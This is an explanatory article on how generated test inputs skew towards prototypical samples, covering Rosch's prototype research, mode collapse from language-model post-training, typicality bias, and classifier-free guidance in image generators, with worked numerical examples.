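# Generated test inputs and the bias towards prototypical samples

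## What generated test inputs are for, and what makes a sample prototypical

A generated test input is a picture, text or conversation that researchers produce with a generative model to find out how another system behaves. Researchers use these inputs to test image classifiers, to test reward models (which score a chatbot's answers or behaviour, ideally as people would), and to check explanations of what single neurons in a network respond to. But generative models tend to return the most easily recognised version of whatever the prompt names, so a system can pass a generated test and then fail on the more varied inputs it receives in use.

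In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) used a text-to-image model to generate 50 images for each object category they were checking, then ran the images through ResNet18, a standard network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Neuron 504 in its output layer stands for "coffee mug". The generated mugs activated this neuron slightly more strongly than photographs of real mugs did.

If someone had only the 50 generated mugs, high activations on all of them would be decent evidence that neuron 504 responds to mugs of the sort the generator produces. But 50 clean mugs would be little help in determining whether it also responds to a chipped mug lying on its side in a sink, half covered by a plate.

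### What people test, and why they generate the inputs

The mug pictures are *probe inputs*, which are inputs that someone makes or chooses to learn how a system behaves. The text-to-image model is the *generator*, and the network or neuron being examined is the *system under test*. A tester can check how often a classifier picks the right category, or whether a reward model scores good answers higher than bad ones and whether its score changes when an irrelevant detail does. The system under test can also be a *feature*, meaning a neuron or a direction in a network's activations that researchers treat as a unit and give a meaning. The tester then checks whether the feature's activation matches that meaning. For example, a "coffee mug" neuron should be active for mugs and inactive for most other things.

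Real inputs would often be better than generated ones, but they are often unavailable for testing open-ended descriptions of neurons. Kopf and colleagues point out that when a method can describe a neuron in any words, it is hard to collect natural images that match, because no dataset has labelled photographs for every possible phrase. In other cases, real examples exist but are unlabelled or too expensive to label, or the events in question are rare.

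*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives a more interesting reason. If a photograph of a lawn mower on grass activates a neuron, a researcher can't tell from the photograph alone whether the grass matters. A synthetic picture can show this, because everything in it is there because it raised the activation. This argument holds when the neuron's response guides how the picture is generated. When a text prompt guides it instead, a generator asked for a lawn mower may add grass by default, and the tester again can't tell which of the two matters. To separate them, the tester has to ask for a mower on concrete and then check that the generator drew one.

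### The distribution tested and the distribution meant

Write P for the *target distribution*: the inputs, with their frequencies, about which the test is meant to support a conclusion. Write Q for the *generated distribution*: the inputs, with their frequencies, that the generator actually returns. If s(x) is the score of the system under test on input x (1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, say), then averaging over generated inputs estimates

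E_Q[s(x)], the expected score under Q,

while the conclusion people want to draw concerns

E_P[s(x)], the expected score under P.

As an invented example, suppose 60% of the mug photographs a classifier will be used on show an upright mug with its handle in view, and the other 40% show something more awkward. The classifier gets 95% of the upright mugs right and 55% of the awkward ones, so its accuracy under P is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.79. If a generator produces only valid pictures of mugs but draws upright ones 98% of the time, the accuracy under Q is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.55 ≈ 0.94. The test therefore overstates the classifier's accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

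Generating more pictures does not correct the mismatch. The standard error of the measured accuracy is about 3 points with 50 generated mugs and about 0.3 points with 5,000, but both estimates are centred on 0.94. The larger test can be more misleading because its error bar is smaller. The mismatch does no harm if the classifier is equally good at both kinds of mug, and a tester who knows how often each kind occurs under P can sometimes correct for it numerically. The error can also be larger than the calculation suggests, because a generated awkward mug may differ from a photographed one in ways that change the score.

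The tester also has to choose P. For a shop's product classifier, it might be the distribution of photographs that customers upload next year. For the claim "this neuron detects mugs", it is much less clear what the right frequencies are, or whether frequencies matter at all. Using real photographs does not settle this, because ImageNet, the labelled collection from which Kopf and colleagues took their natural images, has its own distribution, which need not be the target.

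### Four things people mean by "typical"

People who complain that a generator's output is "too typical" tend to confuse four ideas: the sample is prototypical, it is the most probable one, it is typical of its distribution in the technical sense, and the set it belongs to lacks diversity.

The word *prototypical* comes from the psychology of categories. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, Eleanor Rosch (1975) gave 209 students lists of 50 to 60 members of ten everyday categories, such as fruit, bird and furniture, and asked them to rate how well each member fitted their idea of the category, from 1 (best fit) to 7. The instructions explained the task with dogs, describing a retriever or a German shepherd as "a very doggy dog" and a Pekinese as less so. When Rosch randomly split the students into halves, the average ratings of the two halves correlated at .97 or higher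 in every category. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of the students gave the top-rated member a 1.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested the hypothesis that the best examples of a category have the most in common with its other members and the least in common with other categories. They asked 400 students to list the attributes of 120 objects, 20 from each of six categories. They weighted each attribute by the number of objects in the category that shared it, then scored each object by adding up the weights of its attributes. Hardly any attribute belonged to all 20 members of a category, but the objects with the highest scores were mostly those that earlier raters had called the best examples. Further experiments supported the second part of the hypothesis, about other categories. Rosch, in *Principles of Categorization*, defines a prototype as containing the attributes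 most representative of items inside the category and least representative of items outside it.

That second half matters for testing. On this account, a prototypical mug is the one that least resembles bowls, vases and jugs, and a mug classifier has to tell mugs apart from exactly those objects much of the time. Using artificial categories made of letter strings, Rosch and Mervis found that people learned prototypical members more easily and identified them faster. The same items may not be easy for a neural network, but a test set full of prototypes would probably be easy.

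Being prototypical is different from being common. *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories* (Uyeda and Mandler, 1980) reports ratings by students in San Diego, with 50 raters for each category and 1 as the best score. As a bird, the robin has an average rating of 2.16 and the chicken 4.32, although there are far more chickens than robins. (Birds are a slightly weak example, because the ratings correlate with Rosch's at only .71, compared with .93 for fruit.) A random sample of the world's birds will include a lot of chickens, but a friend asked to draw a bird probably won't draw a chicken.

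The *most probable* sample, or *mode*, is the single input to which a distribution gives the highest probability or density. In high dimensions, random draws typically differ from the mode in many ways. Suppose a mug photograph has 100 independent details, such as the angle, the lighting or a crack in the glaze, and each takes its usual value nine times in ten. The most probable photograph has no unusual details, and its probability is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about one in 38,000. About 94% of photographs have between 5 and 15 unusual details. Any *particular* photograph with ten unusual details is about 3.5 billion times less probable than the one with none, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose which ten details are unusual, so nearly every photograph has some unusual details.

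The photographs with roughly ten oddities are *typical* in the technical sense. The team behind the statistics software Stan describes the *typical set* of a distribution as, roughly, the central band of log density into which almost all random draws fall. The flawless mug lies outside that band because it is too probable. A generator that returned flawless mugs would therefore produce samples close to the prototype and the mode, but quite *atypical* of mug photographs. The term is confusing because people who work on language models usually call a text typical when it is familiar, which is closer to Rosch's idea than to the typical set.

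*Low diversity* is a property of a set of samples, so it can't be judged from a single sample. A set of fifty near-copies of the same cracked, overturned mug has almost no diversity, yet none of its members is prototypical. One prototypical mug in a varied set isn't a problem, since upright mugs with visible handles do exist.

### The grey square

The difference between the mode and a typical sample matters for studying neurons. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) investigates what a neuron responds to by starting from random noise and adjusting the image step by step to raise the neuron's activation. The resulting images often look unlike the real photographs that activate the same neuron. Huszár (2017) replied in *Gaussian Distributions are Soap Bubbles* that this is unsurprising. For example, if a neuron responds perfectly to images of Gaussian noise, which look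 like the static of an untuned television, the image that activates it most may be a plain grey square.

Suppose a noise image has 100 by 100 pixels, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 (mid-grey) and standard deviation 1. The mode is the all-grey image. A noise image's distance from it is the square root of the sum of 10,000 squared draws, which is very close to 100 every time. The noise images therefore lie in a thin shell around the grey image, with practically none in between, which explains the soap bubble of the title. If the neuron's activation follows the log density of the noise distribution, which up to a constant is minus half the squared distance, then every noise image scores around −5,000 and the grey image scores 0. An optimiser that increases the activation therefore moves through the shell to the grey image, in a region where there are practically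 no noise images.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, retell the example as a warning against assuming that a visualisation represents how a neuron behaves. Conversely, Huszár also concludes that a strange optimal image does not prove that the neuron detects something other than what one first thought. The example is a thought experiment, so it shows only what may happen. A neuron that responded most strongly to the amount of contrast found in noise would have noise as its optimum. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) studied actual networks and found, in *Don't trust your eyes*, that they process optimised visualisations very differently from natural images.

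A text-to-image model draws samples and does not search for an optimum, so the grey square doesn't illustrate what goes wrong when someone asks for 50 mugs. The way developers train and sample from generators still pulls the images towards the prototype, but more weakly.

### From optimised pixels to generated pictures

Searching for the input that most excites a neuron is called *activation maximisation*. Done directly on pixels, with nothing to hold the image to anything natural, it tends to yield unrecognisable patterns that the network nevertheless scores highly. Nguyen and colleagues dealt with this in 2016 by putting a generator network between the search and the pixels. Their generator G turns a list of numbers, a code y, into a realistic picture. The search adjusts only the code, looking for the y that maximises

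(activation of the neuron on G(y)) − λ × (size of y),

where the small penalty, with λ = 0.005, keeps the code from running off to extreme values. Whatever the search finds, it is something the generator can draw.

The pictures were far more recognisable than earlier ones. The researchers tried many settings at random and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They also reported no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable it was. Choosing settings by appearance was sensible for making pictures that people could interpret, but it biases the images towards recognisable ones if they are used as a sample of what excites a neuron.

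A few months later, several of the same researchers described a drawback of the method in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016), using the cardoon, a relative of the artichoke, as an example. Random cardoon photographs from the training data vary a good deal, but the earlier method kept returning a close-up of a single plant against a green background, even when the search began from different random points. Its pictures closely matched the nine real photographs that most strongly activated the cardoon neuron, which makes sense because the method searches for images that produce the strongest response.

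Their repair was to replace the search for a maximum with something closer to random sampling. Each step changes the image x by

ε₁ × (direction that makes x more like a generic real image) + ε₂ × (direction that raises the classifier's confidence in the class) + random noise of size ε₃.

In these terms, the older method set ε₃ to zero and had only a crude substitute for the ε₁ term, which pulled the code towards zero. When Nguyen and colleagues added noise and a learned model of realistic codes, the samples still looked much like the old ones. They suspected that the learned model was poor, and results improved once they made the generator itself part of that model, so that a code had to stay much the same when turned into a picture and back. Judging by the paper's side-by-side panels, the final cardoon pictures reflect the variety of random cardoon photographs much better.

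### Coverage, validity and difficulty

The cardoon images had low *coverage*, the share of the target distribution's kinds of input that a test set contains. Each close-up was a good image of a cardoon, but the set left out most of the ways cardoons appear in photographs.

*Validity* is whether an individual input is really an instance of its label. Kopf and colleagues note that text-to-image models can have trouble with very abstract phrases such as "white objects". If the generated picture doesn't show white objects, a neuron described as detecting them can stay inactive without the description being wrong or the neuron malfunctioning. A tester who counts this as a failure attributes the generator's error to the system being tested.

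*Difficulty* is how hard a valid input is for the system under test. The generated coffee mugs from the beginning activated neuron 504 slightly more than real mugs did, and the median over 50 categories showed a small difference in the same direction in all four networks that Kopf and colleagues tried. They consider the difference too small to matter for their purposes. Activation is also not an error rate, so this only hints that the generated mugs were easier.

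A test set's difficulty, validity and coverage can vary independently. Fifty photographs of mugs seen from directly above might all be hard and valid but cover almost nothing. A test set can also look hard because half its pictures are botched. Steps that improve one property may worsen another. For example, a researcher who discards every picture that a checker does not recognise at once will raise validity, but is likely to discard pictures of odd but genuine mugs along with the botched ones.

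### AUC

The result of many of these tests is an *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), also abbreviated AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. A value of 1 means that every positive scores higher than every negative, and 0.5 is chance level.

The AUC is the fraction of pairs in which the mug gives the higher activation. For example, if three pictures of mugs give a neuron activations of 5, 4 and 2, and two control pictures of other things give 3 and 1, there are 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of a mug and a control. The mug's activation is higher in every pair except 2 against 3, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie usually counts as one half, but the formula in Kopf and colleagues counts it as zero, which could matter for a neuron whose activation is often exactly zero. The AUC depends only on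 the order of the activations, so raising the 5 to 500 would not change it.

Suppose the mug with activation 2 was photographed from above, and the generator never draws mugs from that angle. It draws another upright mug instead, with an activation of 4.5. The mug now has the higher activation in all six pairs, so the AUC rises to 1 even though the neuron hasn't changed.

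## Why language and image generators favour typical samples

If a generator never draws a mug from above, its training data may have contained few such images. Or it may have contained plenty, but something the developers did later made them rare in the output. In language models, this later cause is mostly *post-training*, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. In image models, it is often *guidance*, a sampler setting that makes pictures match their captions more clearly.

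A language model starts as a *base model*, which developers train to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, where the model learns to imitate example answers. The model then goes through *preference training*, where it learns to produce answers that people, or models used in their place, rate highly. Developers often add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

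The finished assistants can be repetitive. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, report that GPT-5.5 kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when they asked it for a random city. Researchers call it *mode collapse* when a generator's output concentrates on few of the forms it could produce. A collapsed generator often returns the most familiar example, though not always, since Valparaíso is hardly a prototypical city. One explanation for this tendency starts with the people who rate the answers.

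### Raters who prefer familiar text

Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and that they judge easily read text to be truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters bring this habit to chatbot answers, and favour the more familiar of two equally good ones. They call this *typicality bias*, and write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

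r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. The term π_ref(y | x) is the probability the base model gives the answer, which stands in for familiarity. If α is positive, the answer that is more probable under the base model gets the higher reward when two answers are equally good.

To test this, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the more likely answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The fitted α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

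Some of this may not be bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in how clear, complete or well organised they are, and a base model trained on a lot of competent prose will probably assign a higher probability to the better-written one. Matching the pairs on correctness doesn't remove this difference, so part of α may reflect real differences in quality.

### How a small preference sharpens the output

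Preference training usually aims for a high reward while penalising the model for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The model's distribution π should maximise

(expected reward) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where a small β means a weak penalty. This problem has a known exact solution:

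π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

Each answer starts with its base probability, and the exponential multiplies it by more the higher the reward. Now put the reward with typicality bias into the exponential. The term α log π_ref(y | x) turns into a factor of π_ref(y | x) to the power α/β. The noise gives the same factor for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels once the probabilities add up to 1. What remains is

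π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Without typicality bias, γ is 1, and equally good answers keep the shares they had in the base model. Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which shifts probability from the rarer answers to the more common ones.

Suppose a prompt has four equally good kinds of answer, with base shares of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. If α equals β, then γ is 2, so we square the shares to get 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025. We then divide by their sum, 0.365, to get new shares of about 0.685, 0.247, 0.062 and 0.007. The most common kind goes from being ten times as frequent as the rarest to a hundred times. A tester who draws 50 answers has about a 92% chance of seeing the rarest kind at least once under the base shares, but only about 29% under the sharpened shares. At γ = 5, the most common kind would make up 93% of the output.

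The example treats each kind as a single text, but the formula applies to individual texts. Suppose half of a base model's coffee jokes are observations about office life, spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, and 5% are one pun that always has the same wording. Squaring each text's probability gives the office jokes a total weight of 1,000 × 0.0005² = 0.00025 and the pun a weight of 0.05² = 0.0025. The pun is now ten times more common than the office jokes, although it started out ten times rarer. The most favoured text may therefore be a stock phrase, and it need not resemble the other members of its category in the way that Rosch's prototypes do.

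The HelpSteer estimate also doesn't establish the value of γ in practice, because its α was fitted to log-probabilities per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 per token becomes about 0.003 for the whole answer, which gives a γ of only about 1.03 when β = 0.1. That could still matter, because whole answers can differ a lot in log-probability. A gap of 30 would multiply the more likely answer's relative probability by an extra factor of about 2.4. The test supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show how much of the observed collapse typicality bias explains.

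### What preference training adds by itself

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the same exact solution and find a problem that remains even if the reward model is perfect. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference training with a reward model.) They want a model to give each answer as often as people prefer it. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives A 80% of the time. With β = 1, training leads to A in

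0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 90%

of cases, because it multiplies people's preference by the reference model's existing skew. A smaller β makes this much worse. At β = 0.1 the odds of 7 to 3 go to the tenth power, and B practically disappears. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case *preference collapse*.

If people are indifferent between A and B, this mechanism leaves the reference model's 80% and 20% unchanged. It therefore can't explain why equally good answers become less evenly spread than they were in the base model, whereas typicality bias would. But answers rarely tie exactly, and a small β amplifies even a slight difference in reward.

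Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. Without restrictions, the bonus made text from the small model OPT-1.3B about as predictable as random words. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options per token, was 2,344, against about 7 with the usual penalty. They then limited the bonus to answers that were already plausible under the reference model. Even a perfect version of this method would produce answers in proportion to how much people prefer them, and that mix may be quite different from the inputs a system receives in use.

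*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward. If one answer scores 1.00 and another 0.99, the policy with the highest average reward gives the first answer every time. On this account, the KL penalty only holds the collapse back, and developers must tune it carefully for it to work.

### Narrow examples and ordinary fitting error

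Supervised fine-tuning can make a model's output less varied, even without ratings. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time". A second model labelled each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other attributes, and the researchers measured how varied the labels were. In both the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones when asked directly. When the researchers fine-tuned models themselves, variety fell as they added examples and as the model fitted the examples more closely.

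Their explanation is that example answers teach a model both how to respond and which subjects to choose. If the examples cover few subjects, a capable model learns that narrow choice too. In at least one case, researchers found the source of a pattern in the data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) recounts how Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story pattern with an Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model.

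Assistants receive their prompts inside a *chat template*, a fixed set of markers that show whose turn it is. This template also makes their answers to open-ended prompts more similar, even with more random sampling. Answers vary most when formatting is minimal. The markers may cue the narrow style that the model learned during fine-tuning.

A model with limited data may also get the probabilities somewhat wrong. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, study this with the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. They divide the model's collision probability by that of the people it should imitate. A ratio above 1 means mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means the model is *over-dispersed*, or more varied than the people. In the example with four kinds of answer, sharpening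 raises the collision probability from 0.365 to about 0.534, which is about 1.46 times the base model's.

Random error tends to raise the ratio. Suppose people answer yes and no equally often, and a developer fits many models, half of which give yes 70% of the time and half 30%. The models are right on average, but each has a collision probability of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, where the correct value is 0.5. Systematic error can lower the ratio. If 90% of people answer yes and an undertrained model gives yes only 70% of the time, the collision probability is 0.58 when it should be 0.82.

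Skobelev and colleagues found both signs in real models. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of four small models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 before fine-tuning, while the fourth was close to 1. On programming problems, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, and the two Qwen models wrote programs with more varied structures than human programmers did. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 real survey answers, all four models stayed within 10% of the correct ratio. Fine-tuning on fewer answers could make the ratio worse. On one survey, the ratio for the model that began close to 1 rose to 2.22 before it recovered.

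If fine-tuning moves a model towards the variety of its training examples, this result can be reconciled with Springer and colleagues' finding that more fine-tuning made their stories less varied. The example answers that developers use to make assistants are often less varied than answers from thousands of survey respondents.

### Where in training the variety goes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, could separate some of these causes because the developers of the open model Olmo 3 released copies from every stage of post-training. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they drew 16 answers from each copy and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

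| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version, which reasons before it answers, lost most of its variety before any preference training. Its fine-tuning examples came from only two other models. The Instruct version was fine-tuned from the Think model, but its examples came from a wider mix of sources, and it regained some variety. It then lost more than Think did in preference training, when it had more left to lose. Typicality bias can't have directly caused most of the loss in Think, but it may have caused it indirectly, because the two models that supplied the examples had been through post-training themselves.

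The RL-Zero models, which go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept nearly all of their variety. This is evidence against the idea that maximising average reward is the main cause of lost diversity. The results on grade-school mathematics fit that idea better. There, a single stage of reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct version, probably by concentrating its output on one successful way of solving the problems. The comparison covers a single family of fairly small models, and the versions differ in more than one respect, so it narrows down the causes but doesn't show how much each contributes.

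Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers and isn't worth having. When Karouzos and colleagues looked at correct answers alone, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% on a set of short programming tasks.

Their results also show that a tester could easily miss the narrowing. On story prompts, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A tester who checked a generated test set for repeated phrases would have judged the narrower model to be more varied.

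Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, provide some further evidence on the role of raters. They simulated groups of people using five pairs of models, each with one model that had preference training and one that did not. They asked the simulated people which colour they associated with words such as "chalk", or whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. The models with preference training generally produced more uniform groups, and no model matched the variety of real people. In four of the five pairs, the preferences came from AI systems, so human raters' taste for the familiar can't have acted directly, though the AI raters may have learned it from people.

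So typicality bias is probably one cause among several, and in a model like Olmo 3 Think it is probably not the largest.

### Why a higher temperature is not enough

If sharpening raises probabilities to a power, raising them to the reciprocal power can reverse it. A sampling *temperature* of T raises the model's token probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them, so in the example with γ = 2, a temperature of 2 would restore the base shares exactly. But a real answer consists of many tokens, and at every step this temperature also raises the chance of thousands of tokens that make no sense there.

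Banayeeanzade and colleagues examined 14 language models and described two obstacles to varied output. First, the models concentrate their probability on a few of the valid next tokens. When asked for a random US state, for instance, a model can rank the valid continuations above everything else and still give them very unequal probabilities. Second, in open-ended writing, lower-ranked valid tokens are mixed with invalid ones, so no cut-off in the ranking can keep all the valid tokens without also keeping some invalid ones.

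The losses multiply over the length of an answer. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that as the required validity approaches 100%, adjusting temperature alone preserves at most about half the possible diversity at each position where the model has a choice. Ten such positions would preserve at most about a thousandth. The model still contains the valid alternatives, however. When the researchers restricted the first two steps to tokens that a judge model had marked as valid, a score for variety in meaning reached 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary filtering method. They analysed the finished model and did not determine which stage of training produced its loss of diversity.

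### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the model for several replies and the probability of each, for example five jokes about coffee rather than one. They call this method *verbalized sampling*. They reason that a collapsed model returns the most probable reply to whatever prompt it receives. If the prompt asks for one joke, that reply is one particular joke. In their illustration, the model answers five such requests with the same pun, about coffee that went to the police because it got mugged. The most probable reply to a request for five jokes is a list, which is unlikely to contain the same joke five times.

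*Verbalized Sampling* compares this with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list of five. The diversity score in the table is 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between answers. The ratings come from people who scored pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and measure | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
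| Poems, diversity score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, diversity score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, diversity score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Zhang and colleagues report that, for creative writing, lists with probabilities score 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as single answers. Much of this gain comes from asking for a list at all. By the automatic score, a plain list achieves about 90% of the gain for jokes and about 60% for stories. For stories, however, human raters saw almost no gain from the plain list but did see one when probabilities were added.

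A later comparison, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to verbalized sampling. It scores each set of answers by adding up the quality of the distinct ones and dividing by the best possible total. The study's usual prompt asks a model to list as many valid answers as it can. With 50 answers to each open-ended question, GPT-4o scored 11.0% with this prompt, 8.7% with probabilities added to it, and 7.3% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. Llama 8B scored 10.0% with the plain list and about 9% with either of the others. On simple questions with a fixed set of answers, adding probabilities to the list prompt helped Llama slightly and hurt GPT-4o. The difference from the earlier result may come from the longer lists, the different models or the scoring, which gives credit for quality as well as variety.

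Liu and colleagues found that answers in long lists became worse further down the list, and that with a randomly chosen model they were only about a third as long as answers given individually. This is a serious drawback for someone who wants realistic test inputs, but less so for someone who wants a list of topics to write inputs about.

A generator also handles each separate request without access to its earlier outputs, so it can return a varied list each time and still repeat itself across the whole test set. Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured this repetition in characters' names across 44,782 stories from 20 models. Without countermeasures, the chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name averaged 7.3%. Banning the overused names led the models to overuse new ones. When the model wrote the story with blanks for the names and then proposed several sets of names with probabilities,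 repetition fell by 89% on average. With a running count of the names already used, the chance of a shared name fell to 0.4%.

More variety helps a tester only if it brings the generated distribution closer to the target distribution. Zhang and colleagues checked this directly, using real conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. When language models played the person deciding whether to donate, verbalized sampling brought the distribution of donations closer to the human one, although the simulated replies were still more complex than the ones people wrote.

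### Collapse and truncation in older image generators

Image researchers encountered mode collapse earlier, in *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of a generator that produces images and a discriminator that classifies images as real or generated. Training rewards the generator for images that the discriminator classifies as real. Once the generator can produce convincing upright mugs, training gives it little immediate reward for learning to produce any other mugs. In theory, the discriminator should become more likely to reject upright mugs when they come up too often, but in practice training doesn't reliably correct the imbalance.

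Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs Actually Learn the Distribution?*, used the birthday paradox to estimate how many distinct pictures a GAN could produce. If a batch of about 400 generated faces contains a near-duplicate pair at least half the time, the generator can produce only around 400², or 160,000, distinct faces. They got roughly this result for a popular design trained on about 200,000 photographs.

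Developers also narrowed the output on purpose. A GAN turns a list of random numbers, usually drawn from a normal distribution, into a picture. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) used *truncation*, redrawing any number further from zero than a chosen threshold. A lower threshold gave cleaner pictures but less variety. Like the grey square among noise images, the truncated lists lie closer to the centre than nearly all the lists used in training.

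### Guidance favours pictures that are easy to classify

Most recent image generators are *diffusion models* or close relatives, which start from random noise and turn it into a picture over many steps. They usually rely on a method from Ho and Salimans (2022), *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At each step, the model predicts how to remove noise twice, once with the caption and once without it. The sampler then uses

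(prediction with caption) + w × (prediction with caption − prediction without caption).

The difference between the two predictions is the caption's contribution, and the *guidance weight* w exaggerates it. Write x for a picture and c for its caption. By Bayes' rule, the probability p(c | x) that a picture belongs to the caption is proportional to p(x | c)/p(x). Exaggerating the caption's contribution therefore amounts, roughly, to sampling pictures in proportion to

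p(x | c) × p(c | x)^w.

The factor p(c | x) acts like a classifier's confidence in the caption, although there is no separate classifier. With w = 0, the sampler follows the model's distribution of pictures for the caption. As w grows, pictures that unmistakably match the caption come to dominate the samples.

Suppose an upright mug and a mug seen from above are equally likely under p(x | c), but the implicit classifier gives the upright one a confidence of 0.9 and the other only 0.3. With w = 3, the formula makes the upright mug (0.9/0.3)³ = 27 times as likely as the other. Views from above drop from half of these pictures to about one in 28. Software often states the setting as 1 + w, so the value of 7.5 familiar to many Stable Diffusion users corresponds to w = 6.5.

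Guidance favours pictures that distinguish the caption from its alternatives, whereas typicality bias favours answers that are common in the base model. Guidance therefore works against pictures that are common but ambiguous. The pictures it favours are closer to Rosch's prototypes, which share the fewest attributes with neighbouring categories. This would also fit the slightly higher activations that Kopf and colleagues measured for generated mugs, though that comparison did not isolate guidance as the cause.

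Real samplers follow the formula only approximately, because they apply the correction to noisy, half-finished pictures. Repeating this does not amount to sampling finished pictures from the product above. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) prove in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that neither of two standard samplers produces that distribution in general. The 27-to-1 preference therefore shows the direction of the effect, but a real generator's preference could be weaker or stronger.

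Ho and Salimans measured the trade-off on small ImageNet pictures with two scores. The *Inception Score* is high when a classifier is confident about each picture and the pictures cover many classes. The *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID) compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, so it gets worse (higher) when variety is missing. As the guidance weight w rose from 0 to 4, the Inception Score improved from about 54 to 260, while FID worsened from about 1.8 to 26. The best FID came at w = 0.1. Pictures that are easy to classify raise the Inception Score, but that ease also makes them doubtful as a test of classifiers.

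Some of the improvement in quality is possible without losing variety. In *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) replaced the prediction made without a caption with one from a smaller, less trained model that was also given the caption. The difference between the two models' predictions then steers the image away from the weaker model's mistakes, and less towards easily recognised examples.

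### What image generators draw by default

Guidance can only choose among the pictures that a model has learned to associate with a caption, and that range may already be narrow. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, measured what text-to-image models draw when a prompt leaves details open. They used a language model to list attributes that could vary, such as the shape of a cookie, and a model that answers questions about pictures to count what appeared. All 12 generators they tested showed limited variation, and in one example 98% of the cookies were round. *GRADE* attributes much of this to training captions that name an object without mentioning its attributes. If most pictures captioned simply "cookie" show round ones, the model learns to associate the word with round cookies.

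*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what an image model draws by default from what it can draw on request. Among widely used models with 1.5 to 8.1 billion parameters, the larger ones were better at producing requested attributes, but their images varied less when the prompt was general. For one model, the variety in its training images had a correlation of 0.85 with the variety in its default output.

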